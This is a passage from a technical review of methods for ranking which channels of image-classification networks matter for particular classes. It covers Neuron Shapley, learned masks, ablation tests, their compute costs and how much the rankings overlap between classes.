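The Shapley value can't distinguish two channels that can replace each other from two that only work together, although single ablation can. If the network recognised zebras only when $p$ and $q$ were both on, single ablation would give each channel 90, while the Shapley value would again give each 45. Equal sharing also lowers the rank of channels whose feature has many copies. If 20 interchangeable stripe channels shared the 90 points, each would get 4.5 and rank below the grass channel.

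### Making it computable

Inception-v3 has 17,216 channels, so the sum for each one runs over $2^{17{,}215}$ groups. Ghorbani and Zou use three shortcuts.

They begin by sampling. Choosing a group with the weights in the formula is the same as shuffling all the channels and looking at those that come before channel $i$. If $\pi$ is a random order and $S_\pi^i$ is the set of channels before $i$, then

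$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V(S_\pi^i\cup\{i\})-V(S_\pi^i)\big]$$

In practice, the program starts with the whole network, removes channels one by one in a random order and records the fall in performance at each step. It repeats this with new random orders and averages the falls for each channel. In the zebra example, removing a stripe channel causes a fall of 0 if it is removed before the other stripe channel and 90 if it is removed after, so each averages 45. To switch a channel off, Ghorbani and Zou hold it at its mean output, whereas Zhou et al., Morcos et al. and Bau et al. set it to zero.

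Early truncation avoids more than nine tenths of the calculation by cutting each shuffle short. Inception-v3 stops working once it has lost about 10% of its channels at random, and removing the rest can't make it much worse. The program therefore stops removing channels when performance falls below a threshold and gives the remaining channels a zero for that shuffle. Ghorbani and Zou put the threshold at 20% accuracy in one appendix and 10% in another.

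The last shortcut is to stop sampling channels whose place is already clear. Ghorbani and Zou wanted the 100 most important channels, not exact values for all 17,216. After each round, the program calculates a range that probably contains each channel's true value and compares it with the current 100th-highest value. If that value is 0.010, a channel with a range of 0.030 to 0.050 is safely in the top 100, and one with a range of 0 to 0.004 is safely out. Only a channel whose range includes 0.010, such as 0.006 to 0.014, needs more samples. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machines using few coins. In a smaller network with 2,976 channels, this shortcut needed 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling, and the values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) reuses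 the scheme in networks that learn a series of tasks.

The ranges come from the bound

$$|\phi_i-\hat\phi_i|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat\sigma_i^2\ln(2/\delta)}{t_i}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t_i-1)}$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ and $\hat\sigma_i^2$ are the average and variance of the channel's $t_i$ samples, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. With $\delta=0.1$ and the 3,000 rounds that Ghorbani and Zou report for Inception-v3, the last term alone is 0.0023, or about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy. That is good enough to find the channels at the very top, but perhaps not to settle which one is 100th. Ghorbani and Zou note that the bound is pessimistic in practice.

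The fragility that makes truncation possible also makes the method less effective at crediting channels that have spares. In the zebra example, $q$ is already gone half the time when the program removes $p$. In Inception-v3, a round is effectively over after about 1,500 removals, and when the program removes a channel before that point, the chance that its spare has already gone is only about 4% on average. If the zebra pair were part of such a network, and zebra accuracy held up until the network failed, removing $p$ before that point would lower accuracy by about 4 points on average, and removing the grass channel would lower it by 5, so the grass channel would rank first again. Truncation doesn't cause this, because a network that has stopped working has no accuracy left to lose. The two-channel example explains the idea well but overstates how much the method helps with exact spares in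 a large network.

### Class-specific results

Ghorbani and Zou found that removing the 20 channels ranked highest for overall accuracy, out of 17,216, cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 8%. To rank channels for one class, they replaced overall accuracy in $V$ with class recall, the share of the class's images that the network recognises. They also excluded the 20% of channels (about 3,400) that contributed most to overall accuracy, and kept the top 100 of the rest. They used 25 of the class's 50 validation images for the ranking and the other 25 for the test.

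The results cover four classes: carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell. Removing each class's top 40 channels caused a reported "dramatic decline" in its recall but left overall performance intact. The figures given for carousels show recall falling to 20% after ten removals and 8% after 20, or five and then two of the 25 images. Neuron Shapley needed fewer removals to lower recall than rankings by weight size, response strength or single ablation. On carousels, it also did better than conductance.

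The effect on these classes is strikingly large for 40 channels, which make up less than 0.25% of the network. But four classes out of 1,000 is a small selection, and Ghorbani and Zou don't give an average over more. With 25 test images, each image counts for four percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little.

The exclusion rule also limits the zebra list to channels that matter to zebras but don't matter much in general. A channel for fine edges, for example, might be essential to most classes, and the rule would then remove it from the list however much zebras depended on it. This probably makes the list more useful for choosing pictures to look at, since it leaves out channels that would appear for every class. The rule also helps explain why overall performance survived the removals, because it protected the channels that performance depended on most. Finding everything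 the network needs to recognise a zebra also requires a ranking without the exclusion.

### Learning which channels to keep

Instead of removing channels and measuring the damage, one can search directly for a small set that is enough. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, do this with a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the channels of one layer. A 1 keeps a channel and a 0 switches it off. For a photograph $x$ and a chosen number of channels $a$, they look for the mask

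$$m_a=\arg\max_m\;\big[s_c\big(m\otimes A(x)\big)-\lambda R_a(m)\big]$$

where $A(x)$ is the layer's activation maps, $m\otimes A(x)$ is the same maps after multiplication by the mask, and $s_c$ is the resulting score for the correct class.

The penalty $R_a$ makes the mask keep exactly $a$ channels. It sorts the mask's values from lowest to highest and measures their squared distance from a list of zeros followed by $a$ ones. Because the values are sorted, the penalty fixes how many channels are kept but not which ones, so gradient ascent can determine those.

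Fong and colleagues applied the method to a layer of GoogLeNet with 528 channels. For each photograph, they optimised masks of 21 sizes, from 1 channel to all 528, for 300 steps each, and kept the smallest mask that preserved the original class score. In one example, 25 channels were enough. They then averaged these masks over all of a class's validation photographs and ranked the channels by their averages. Since nearly all the mask values are zero or one, a channel's average is roughly the share of the class's photographs whose mask kept it.

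If the layers after the mask were linear, the best mask of size $a$ would keep the $a$ channels with the largest contributions, and no search would be needed. In earlier layers, the mask can reflect how channels interact. It would keep both channels of a pair that only works together, but only one of the two stripe channels, and which one might depend on arbitrary details of the optimisation. If the mask kept $p$ rather than $q$ on every photograph, $q$ would get an average of zero.

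A set of 25 channels can match the original class score partly because the mask has removed channels that lower it, so the set may be smaller than the one the network relies on. Because the search uses only one class's score, it will also keep channels that raise the scores of all classes.

Fong and colleagues show synthesised images for two channels that ranked first for their classes, and judge them "highly class-specific". They don't check how removing the top channels affects recognition of the class, so their ranking is less well tested than those of Bau and colleagues or Ghorbani and Zou.

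### What it costs

The table estimates the work needed to rank the channels of VGG-16 for one class from 50 photographs.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 50 | 50 |
| Conductance, 50 steps | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Single ablation | 211,000 | none |
| Learned masks, one layer only | 315,000 | 315,000 |
| Greedy ablation, first 10 channels | 2.1 million | none |
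| Neuron Shapley, 3,000 rounds ending after 10% of channels | 63 million | none |

These figures are somewhat high, because the passes for masks only need to run through the layers after the mask, and those for single ablation can start at the layer with the missing channel.

Single ablation is practical for someone interested in a few classes. A forward pass takes about a third of the work of a training step, so the 211,000 passes needed for one class would have taken around 20 minutes on the machine that trained VGG-16 in 2014. Casacuberta and colleagues ruled out single ablation because of the computation it requires. Molchanov and colleagues call it "prohibitively costly", but they would have had to repeat it on a whole training set after every removal.

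Ghorbani and Zou write that Neuron Shapley takes about as much computation as conductance. On 100 machines with 12 processor cores each, the overall ranking of Inception-v3's channels took 21 hours with Neuron Shapley and 19 with conductance. But they calculated conductance separately for each channel. The faster formula gives the values for all channels at once, so their 100 images and 50 steps would need 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes, not the 46 million of each that they report. Their count for Neuron Shapley, 45 million forward passes, is also hard to reconstruct. At most 1,500 removals in each of 3,000 rounds gives up to 4.5 million evaluations. Each evaluation uses 128 images, so this would be up to 576 million passes if we count each image separately.

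Some gradient methods can also detect spares, channels that can replace each other. Suppose the zebra score is $90\min(p+q,1)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the activations of two channels and both equal 1. The gradient is zero for both channels, so activation times gradient scores them zero, as does single ablation. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual activations. The gradient is 90 for the first half of the path, where $p+q$ is below 1, and zero for the rest, so each channel gets $90\times\tfrac12=45$, the same as its Shapley value.

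A method that needs little compute can therefore shortlist channels for ablation. If integrated gradients supplied a shortlist of 200 channels, removing each in turn would take only 10,000 forward passes. The greedy procedure could then search the shortlist for spares, using about 10,000 passes per channel removed.

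## How much does the ranking change with the class?

Each of these methods ranks channels for one class at a time, so the computation grows with the number of classes. The number of pictures to look at grows more slowly if classes share some of their top channels. If zebras and fire engines had the same top channels, a class-specific ranking would have little point.

### The images and the output

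The class enters most rankings in two places. The researcher averages over images of the class and explains the network's output for it. These are normally the same class, but they don't have to be. If $X_d$ is a set of images of class $d$, and $m_k^c(x)$ is the importance of channel $k$ to the output for class $c$ on image $x$, then

$$I_k(c,d)=\frac{1}{|X_d|}\sum_{x\in X_d}m_k^c(x)$$

The table gives hypothetical contributions for four channels in a last layer like ResNet-50's. Each contribution is a weight times a mean activation.

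| Channel | Cat images, cat score | Cat images, dog score | Dog images, cat score | Dog images, dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat face | 4 | −2 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Snout | −0.6 | 1.2 | −2 | 4 |
| Sofa | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To find out which channels push cat images towards "dog", we keep the cat images but look at the dog score instead of the cat score. Fur contributes most to the dog score on these images, but it contributes just as much to the cat score. We therefore subtract each channel's contribution to the cat score from its contribution to the dog score. The difference is 0 for fur and sofa, −6 for the cat face and 1.8 for the snout, so the snout channel is the one that pushes these images towards "dog".

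Keeping the same output but changing the images shows how a channel's contribution depends on the images. The sofa channel adds 1 to the cat score on cat images and 0.5 on dog images, because the cats were photographed indoors more often than the dogs. Its weight is the same for the cat and dog scores, so it doesn't help the network tell cats from dogs.

For a different class, Summit changes only the images, since it never uses the class score, and a ranking by the last layer's weights changes only the output. Lo and colleagues define their gradient as a list with one entry per class. They use the entry for the correct class, but note that the other entries show how a channel contributes to a mistake. To measure this with ablation, one would count how many cats the network classifies as dogs before and after switching off a channel.

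### Measuring how similar two rankings are

Spearman's rank correlation compares two whole rankings. If $d_k$ is the difference between the two positions of channel $k$, and there are $n$ channels with no ties, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

This is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Someone who will look at only the top few channels should also count how many channels appear in both top-$k$ lists. Each of the $k$ channels on one list has a chance of $k/n$ of being on an unrelated list of the same length, so the expected overlap is

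$$k\cdot\frac{k}{n}=\frac{k^2}{n}$$

Two top-20 lists chosen at random from a layer of 512 channels would share 0.78 channels on average. They would share four or more in fewer than one in a hundred comparisons.

Low overlap between classes can also come from noise, so it helps to know how well two rankings for the same class agree. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units*, measured this for hognose snakes in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Their method ranks a channel highly if its strongest responses form a similar spatial pattern on most of the class's images, and it doesn't use the class score. They drew 100 random sets from a pool of 1,000 photographs and ranked the channels separately for each set. With 100 photographs per set, the ten channels that appeared most often in the top 20 were there in over 90% of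 the sets, on average. Looking only at these ten channels overstates the agreement, but chance agreement would be far lower.

If rankings from two separate samples of cats have a correlation of only 0.3, and the same is true of dogs, we shouldn't expect the cat and dog rankings to correlate by much more than 0.3, even if the two classes use exactly the same channels. As a rough guide,

$$\rho_{\text{observed}}\approx\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_c\,r_d}$$

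where $r_c$ and $r_d$ are the correlations between separate samples of the same class.

### Five faces and 23 channels

Lo and colleagues list the eight strongest and eight weakest of the 23 convolutional channels in their face-recognition network, according to the class gradient, for five of the network's 15 people. The table below shows how many channels each pair of top-eight lists has in common.

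| | Person 10 | Person 12 | Person 14 | Person 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 7 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Person 10 | | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Person 12 | | | 2 | 6 |
| Person 14 | | | | 1 |

Two people share 4.3 of their eight channels on average, compared with $8^2/23=2.8$ expected by chance. People 7 and 12 have the same eight channels, which would happen by chance about once in 490,000 pairs. People 7 and 14 share two, which is slightly below 2.8 but quite compatible with chance.

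The lists for people 7 and 12 also show why one measure of similarity isn't enough. Both have the same top eight channels and begin with channel 5 of the first layer, but each person's second channel comes eighth for the other. Within those eight channels, the rank correlation is only 0.05. Over all 23 channels it must be at least 0.8, whatever the order of the seven middle channels that the lists leave out. Someone who looked at the top eight channels would see the same pictures for both faces, but only one of the pictures would be shared if they stopped at the top two.

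Much of the agreement between whole rankings comes from the weakest channels. Four channels are among the eight weakest for all five people, and the lists of the eight weakest overlap by 5.9 channels on average. Lo and colleagues observe that channels that are weak for one class are often weak overall, and suggest that some have saturated or fitted noise. A high rank correlation between two classes may therefore be mostly due to useless channels in the network.

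Person 14 differs from the others largely in which layer the top channels come from. Seven of the top eight are in the last convolutional layer, compared with one each for people 7 and 12. This could reflect something about the face, but it could also come from averaging the gradients over photographs. The largest gradient is 0.25 for person 15 and 0.002 for person 14. If the outputs are probabilities, as is usual in such networks, the gradients are tiny on photographs classified with high confidence, so the few classified with less confidence dominate the average. The dataset has only 11 photographs of each person, so one or two might determine the whole list.

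### Frogs, zebras and cats

For a network trained on ImageNet, Cui, Wang and Wang (2019), in *CHIP*, estimated the importance of channels by switching off random groups of them. They put a gate after each channel in a layer, which either lets its activation map through or replaces it with zeros. For each random setting of the gates, they recorded the mean of every map after its gate and the network's prediction for each class. They then looked for weights $w_k$ that predict the output for class $c$ from these means:

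$$\min_w\;\tfrac12\sum_n h_n\sum_x p_c(x)\Big[\sum_k w_k z_k(x,n)-q_c(x,n)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_k|w_k|$$

Here $z_k(x,n)$ is the mean of channel $k$'s map on image $x$ with gate setting $n$, $q_c(x,n)$ is the resulting prediction for class $c$, and $p_c(x)$ is the prediction of the intact network. The factor $h_n$ gives less influence to settings that close many gates. The last term penalises large weights and makes many weights exactly zero, which leaves a short list of important channels. For VGG-16, Cui and colleagues used about 100 gate settings per training image, or around a hundred million in total.

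In a comparison of bullfrog, tree frog and zebra in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, the two frogs shared more of their important channels with each other than with the zebra. This is expected, but three classes are a small sample, and the method may exaggerate the frogs' similarity. Each image counts in proportion to $p_c(x)$, so a tree frog image to which the network assigns some probability of being a bullfrog also affects the bullfrog weights. The penalty may have the opposite effect, because when two channels nearly always respond together, it may keep one for bullfrogs and the other for tree frogs.

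*ChannelExplorer* finds a similar pattern in activations. For each image, the tool lists the most active channels in a layer. It then compares two images by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of channels on both lists divided by the number on either. In a late layer of Inception-v3, with ten images per class, the lists for bison were similar to those for oxen, and the lists for ibexes were similar to those for bighorn sheep. The most active channels may not be the ones the class scores depend on.

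Casacuberta and colleagues found "no relevant correlation" between PCACE rankings of different ImageNet classes, or between those of different MNIST digits. They conclude that one can't derive an overall ranking directly from the class-specific ones. They don't report coefficients or name the pairs of classes or the layers they compared, so we can't tell whether, for example, the rankings for two dog breeds were more alike than those for a dog and a church.

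The PCACE results probably conflict less with the other results than they appear to. PCACE gives a low rank to channels that respond about equally to all images of a class, so a fur channel could rank low for both cats and dogs. The channels that rank high may instead respond to upholstery for cats and to leads for dogs. Lo and colleagues measure sensitivity, which can be high even for a channel whose activation hardly varies. Noise in the PCACE values could also hide a real similarity between classes.

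We would also expect unrelated classes to share more of their top channels in early layers than in late ones, although none of these comparisons measures how the overlap changes from layer to layer. *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of an aeroplane, for which a layer near the input responds to blue sky and a layer near the output responds to the aeroplane itself. A blue-sky channel could be just as useful for recognising kites and parachutes.

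The size of the network also affects how much the ranking changes with the class. The face network has to recognise 15 people with 23 channels, and faces are much alike, so the classes inevitably share some channels. Even VGG-16 has only 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, fewer than the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. If each class has a top-20 list, the average channel must appear on about 39 lists. A channel can be much more important for zebras than for most classes, but it is unlikely to be important only for zebras.

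Two classes can also share a channel without sharing a feature. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) shows that channel 1660 of a ResNet-50 responds strongly to unrelated things in pictures of digital clocks and of cauliflowers. If this channel ranked high for both classes, it would add one to their overlap without making them similar in any useful sense.

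### Channels that rank high for many classes

Some channels are useful for nearly every class. One channel in the last convolutional layer of the face network is in the top eight for all five people, while chance would produce only 0.12 such channels on average. When Lo and colleagues switched off the strongest channels for person 7 one after another, the network failed to recognise someone else before person 7. Switching off the top ten for any of the five people made it fail on almost everyone. Ten is nearly half the network's convolutional channels, so many other choices of ten would probably have had the same effect, but the result still shows that a class-specific ranking can consist largely of general-purpose channels.

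One remedy is to exclude them. Hohman and colleagues removed five channels that fired on everything, and Ghorbani and Zou left out the 20% of channels that mattered most overall. This is simple but requires a cut-off, so a channel just above it is removed while one just below it keeps its full value.

The other remedy is to rank by the excess over the average class. If there are $C$ classes,

$$E_k^c=I_k(c,c)-\frac1C\sum_{d}I_k(d,d)$$

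In the example with cats and dogs, fur has an excess of 0 for cats, the cat face 2.15 and the sofa 0.25. The sofa gets a positive value because it is more common in the cat photographs. To remove it, we can keep the cat images and subtract the average over outputs only:

$$E_k^{c\,\prime}=I_k(c,c)-\frac1C\sum_d I_k(d,c)$$

With the second formula, fur and sofa both have an excess of 0, and the cat face has 3. This formula uses Shrikumar and colleagues' correction, which subtracts a channel's average weight over all classes. It is better for explaining why the network chose cat over other classes, while the first formula also finds what is typical of cat pictures.

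The classes' values may need to be put on the same scale before they are averaged in the first formula. For the channels that Lo and colleagues list for both people, person 15's gradients are roughly 65 to 300 times as large as person 14's. The average would therefore mostly reflect person 15's gradients, and person 14's excess over that average would mostly reflect them too, with the sign reversed. Dividing each person's values by that person's total would prevent this.

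*ChannelExplorer* instead looks for channels that separate classes. For each channel, it makes a list of the activations on the images of each class, one number per image, and calculates the distance between every two lists:

$$\zeta_k=\sum_{u<v}\lVert a_k^{(u)}-a_k^{(v)}\rVert$$

where $a_k^{(u)}$ is the list for class $u$. A channel that responds equally to everything gets a low value. The *ChannelExplorer* paper reports that, in the last layer of good models, this ordering brought up the most channels that respond to all the images of one class and few others. In a late layer of Inception-v3, for example, the top two responded specifically to tiger sharks.

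The formula adds up all the pairs, so it ranks channels by how well they separate the chosen classes overall. To rank channels for tiger sharks specifically, we would add up only the pairs that include tiger sharks. The distance also counts variation within a class. Suppose channel A is always 2 on sharks and always 0 on cats, while channel B has the same average on both and a standard deviation of 1.5 within each. The typical difference between a shark image and a cat image is 2 for A and about 2.1 for B, so B would rank higher although it doesn't separate the classes at all. Dividing the difference between the class averages by the spread within the classes would avoid this.

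A separation ranking depends on which classes the user has loaded. A channel that distinguishes churches from mosques will look useless in a comparison of sharks and cats. The paper warns that channels with low values may still be useful for other classes.

### Classes with subgroups

Averaging over a class works well only when its images are reasonably alike. Suppose a channel contributes 6 to the score on a quarter of the goldfish photographs and nothing on the rest. Its average is 1.5, so it ranks below a channel that contributes 2 on every photograph, even if the first channel is the most important one for that quarter.

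Vu and colleagues looked for such cases with NeuCEPT, which searches each layer for a small set of channels that together contain the available information about the class's output. It then groups the images by their activations on those channels. Besides the channel that separates single goldfish from shoals, they found one in the same layer of Inception-v3 that splits bee pictures into a group showing a single bee and a group mostly showing a large flower or a bunch of flowers. Neither channel is among the most active for its class.

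*ChannelExplorer* gives more examples from Inception-v3. Pictures of oxen split into musk oxen and bulls, and pictures of bison split into cold and hot surroundings. One group of "tiger cats" was actually mislabelled tigers, so a ranking made from the tiger cat images would partly reflect which channels matter for tigers.

Subgroups within a class can also differ in how often the network is right. Vu and colleagues found this in CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In their sample, 60.6% of its pneumonia predictions were correct, but the figure was 91.3% in one subgroup of 180 X-rays and 36.7% in another of 150. In heatmaps, the network appeared to rely on the edge of the image instead of the lungs for the less accurate subgroup. Averaging channel importance over all the pneumonia predictions would combine the channels used for the two subgroups.

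The obvious solution is to group the images first and rank the channels separately in each group. But a clustering program will return as many groups as the user asks for, whether or not the class divides that way. Vu and colleagues asked for four groups in the goldfish and bee examples and illustrate two. A sensible check would be whether the top-ranked channels differ more between two groups than between two random halves of the class.

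### How many pictures for many classes?

Inspecting the top five channels in each layer of VGG-16 takes 65 pictures for one class. The number for several classes depends on how much their lists overlap. If the lists are independent, a given channel in a layer of $n$ channels has a chance of $1-k/n$ of missing any one list, and the expected number of distinct channels on the lists of $C$ classes is

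$$D=n\left[1-\left(1-\frac kn\right)^C\right]$$

With $n=512$, $k=5$ and $C=100$, this gives 320. The table extends the calculation to all 13 convolutional layers, allowing 30 seconds per picture.

| Classes | Distinct channels in one 512-channel layer | Distinct channels in all of VGG-16 | Hours to inspect all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 65 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 48 | 580 | 5 |
| 100 | 320 | 2,960 | 25 |
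| 1,000 | 512 | 4,224 | 35 |

The ranking saves about 86% of the inspection work for ten classes, 30% for 100, and practically nothing for all 1,000. As classes are added, the share of channels to inspect grows fastest in the early layers, because five channels are a larger share of a 64-channel layer than of a 512-channel one.

Real lists will probably overlap more than independent ones. If two of the five places in a 512-channel layer always went to the same general-purpose channels, 100 classes would need about 229 pictures instead of 320. If the 100 classes formed ten groups of related classes, with identical lists within each group, 48 would be enough. Excluding general-purpose channels raises the number again, because it frees places for channels that fewer classes share. It is more efficient to inspect the general-purpose channels once, list them separately, and use the remaining time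 for the channels with the largest excess for each class.

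## How can one tell whether a ranking is right?

Inspecting a handful of channels saves time only if the ranking puts the right ones at the top. Nobody has a list of the right channels for a real network, so researchers test rankings indirectly. Most remove channels in ranked order and measure how the network's performance changes. Researchers can also rank the channels again using other photographs and check whether the same ones come out on top.

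### The deletion test and its controls

A deletion test for zebras has four steps:

1. Divide the zebra photographs into two sets and rank the channels using one of them.
2. Run the intact network on the other set and record class accuracy, here the share of zebras it recognises.
3. Switch off the top channel and record class accuracy again. Keep that channel off, switch off the next one on the list, and so on.
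4. Plot class accuracy against the number of channels removed.

The faster the curve falls, the better the ranking. The counterpart is the preservation test, which switches off everything except the top channels. Let $N$ be the set of all channels, $T_k$ the top $k$, and $\mathrm{acc}_c(S)$ the class accuracy when only the channels in $S$ are on. The two tests measure

$$D(k)=\mathrm{acc}_c(N\setminus T_k),\qquad P(k)=\mathrm{acc}_c(T_k)$$

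A low $D(k)$ means the network needs at least some of the top $k$ channels, and a high $P(k)$ means those channels are enough. Bau and colleagues ran both tests on the ski resort class, but Casacuberta and colleagues didn't run either for PCACE.

Any network fails once enough channels are removed, so a falling curve means little until we compare it with the curve for a random order. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, looked for groups of channels that respond to the same thing in a photograph, such as the clock on a scoreboard. They then set all these channels to zero and averaged the class score over 100 photographs. In ResNet-50, the average fell from 17.2 to 6.4. Removing the same number of channels at random lowered it only to 15.7, and removing as many from outside the groups lowered it to 16.1. Across four convolutional networks, the average fall was 8.6 for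 the chosen channels and 2.35 for random ones.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a similar control in a study of heatmaps. Switching off random channels left the heatmaps' test scores at about 99.5% of their original values, while switching off the same number of channels that supported the prediction substantially lowered the scores for most heatmap methods.

If the ranking covers the whole network, the random channels should also come from the same layers as the top ones. Suppose 15 of the top 20 channels are in early layers. A random draw would come mostly from the later layers, which have more channels, so the test would partly compare early layers with late ones.

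Another common control is to remove the lowest-ranked channels first. With a good ranking, accuracy should stay high through many removals. But removing the bottom $n-k$ of $n$ channels leaves exactly the top $k$, so this is the same test as the preservation curve, plotted in reverse. *READ* (2026) makes the same point about removing regions of a video.

Removing the top channels first is a different test from removing them last, and it can give a different result. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that some methods for ranking parts of an image score well in one order and badly in the other. The same could easily happen with channels.

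Finally, a ranking could do well in a deletion test by listing channels that matter for every class, so the researcher should also record accuracy on the other classes. Melander and colleagues did this when they removed channels for black widows. This control matters even more in preservation tests, because a network that labelled every photograph "zebra" would classify all the zebras correctly.

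### Faces and a cat's tail

Lo and colleagues ran an early version of the test on their 23-channel face network. For each of five people, they set the ten strongest channels to zero one after another, after which the network failed on almost everyone. In a separate run, they did the same with the 20 weakest. With ten of these removed, the overall error was still under 25%. With 15 removed, it was below 50% for many of the lists, so the network could still recognise more than half of the photographs using the remaining eight channels.

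This large difference shows that the effect depends on which ten channels are removed. But Lo and colleagues did not try a random order, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from finding strong channels and how much from avoiding useless ones. Several channels in this network seem to do very little, so a ranking could do fairly well just by putting those last.

The test gives weaker evidence that each ranking is specific to one person. The network failed on person 12 after four removals but on person 10 only after eight. For persons 10 and 15, the error rate on that person rose faster than the overall error rate, as it should if the ranking is class-specific. Lo and colleagues don't claim this for the other three. They also tested on the whole dataset, including the photographs used for training and ranking. A single photograph changes a person's error rate by nine percentage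 points.

Removing weak channels sometimes had odd effects. For person 12, the error rose sharply after seven removals and fell after two more. Lo and colleagues suggest that some weak channels, or groups of them, harm recognition. The ranking method may also be partly responsible, because it measures sensitivity to small changes, and setting a channel to zero can be a large change. Activations in this network range from −1 to 1, so a channel with low sensitivity can still matter if its usual value is far from zero.

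Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, compared a channel ranking with random orders. The ranking came from one photograph of a Birman, a long-haired breed of cat. Shu used each channel in the last layer to reconstruct the photograph, measured how much of the reconstruction's energy (the sum of its squared pixel values) fell on the cat's tail, and ranked the channels most concentrated there first. Shu then applied this ranking to all the Birman test photographs, setting channels to zero and recording the average probability of "Birman". The results for random orders are averages over 50 orders.

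| Channels removed | Top of the list first | Random order | Bottom of the list first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Impressively, an order based on one cat's tail works for other photographs of the breed. But the list ranks channels by where their reconstructions concentrate, without using the class score, so it isn't a ranking of importance for Birmans. The curves also show only the Birman probability, and channels for fluffy tails might matter just as much for other long-haired cats.

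### Neuron Shapley against conductance

To compare Neuron Shapley with conductance, Ghorbani and Zou used each method to rank Inception-v3's channels for the carousel class, with 25 images for each. The table shows the share of carousels the network still recognised after they removed the top channels.

| Channels removed | Ranked by Neuron Shapley | Ranked by conductance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 64% |
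| 20 | 8% | 40% |

If the test set also had 25 images, the gap after ten removals is 11 carousel images. The choice of images is unlikely to explain that gap, although the result covers only one class. Neuron Shapley also did better in an overall ranking, where removing its top 30 channels reduced the network to random guessing, while Conductance needed about twice as many removals. Removing 20 random channels did not change the network's accuracy.

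The test favours Neuron Shapley because its ranking is built from ablations and uses the same measure of performance as the test, while conductance uses the class score. The result therefore shows that Neuron Shapley better predicts what happens when channels are removed, but not that it better explains where the class score comes from or that its top channels would produce more informative pictures.

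However, the similarity between the method and the test doesn't undermine the finding that ablating ten of the network's 17,216 channels was enough to make it miss most carousels. That holds regardless of how the channels were found. The similarity also didn't guarantee Neuron Shapley's result, since single ablation resembles the start of the test even more closely, yet its ranking did worse.

Ghorbani and Zou also compared the methods on a task where removing channels was meant to help. They took a network that classifies photographs of faces by gender and was much less accurate for Black women than for other groups. They removed the channels that most lowered accuracy on a more balanced set of faces. Accuracy on that set rose from 84.9% to 91.7% with Neuron Shapley, and to 88.7% with conductance, for which they removed many more channels. They again calculated Neuron Shapley for the measure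 used in the test. But the improvement is harder to attribute to a side effect of ablation, because disrupting a network is much more likely to harm it than help it.

Comparisons among other methods also depend on the test. *NeurFlow* (2025) compares several ways of scoring the connections between neurons. Integrated gradients had the highest correlations in its test, followed closely by the related method Gradient SHAP. The method Vu and colleagues use in NeuCEPT ranked neurons poorly. But the survey of explanation methods reports that integrated gradients often does badly in tests that remove parts of the image.

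### Zero or the mean?

Training fits a layer to the values it usually receives. If a channel is close to 10 on every photograph, setting it to zero gives the next layer an input that never occurred in training. Some of the damage comes from this unusual input rather than from lost information. Ghorbani and Zou therefore replace a channel's values with their mean, which removes the information but keeps the average signal the same.

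The choice can change the order of the channels. In this hypothetical example, two channels feed directly into the zebra score.

| Channel | Weight | Mean on zebras | Mean on all images | Fall in score, set to zero | Fall in score, set to overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Stripes | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 7 |

If we set each channel to zero, the brightness channel ranks first, even though it responds equally to everything. The stripe channel ranks first if we set each channel to its mean instead. The mean has to come from images of all classes. If we took it from zebras alone, we would set the stripe channel to 4 on every zebra, and the average score wouldn't change.

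Replacing a channel's map with its mean can be unnatural too. A channel that is usually silent and occasionally fires strongly may never produce a flat map at its mean value, and for that channel zero is more typical. It makes sense to run the test with both zero and the mean, and to have most confidence in channels that rank high in both.

With either method, the network moves further from normal operation as more channels are removed. In Shu's experiment, even removing the lowest-ranked channels first eventually caused a sharp drop, and all the orders must end at the same point when every channel is off. The early part of the curve is therefore the most informative.

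### Spares and margins

Redundant channels can make a good ranking look bad. Suppose a ranking puts one of the two interchangeable stripe channels from the earlier example first and the other 300th. The network will still recognise zebras by their stripes until the 300th removal, so the top channel will seem unimportant in the deletion test. In the preservation test, however, a list that leaves out one stripe channel will look complete, because the other is enough to recognise zebras.

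Redundancy can also make it hard to distinguish a good ranking from a random one. Shu kept 10% of the last-layer channels of ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, and trained a new classifier on them to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell from 88.2% to 87.5% with Shu's selection method, 87.4% with the most active channels and 87.5% with random ones. With 2% of the channels, about 21, the figures were 82.2%, 80.2% and 80.7% respectively, so random channels did slightly better than the most active ones. Retraining makes this test easier to pass than an ordinary preservation test, because the new classifier can adapt to whichever channels remain.

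Removing a channel can also lower a class's score substantially without changing its accuracy. If the zebra score is 20 and the highest rival score is 12, removing a channel that contributes 7 points leaves zebra ahead by 13 to 12, so accuracy doesn't change. If a class leads by only one point, removing a channel that contributes 2 points causes an error.

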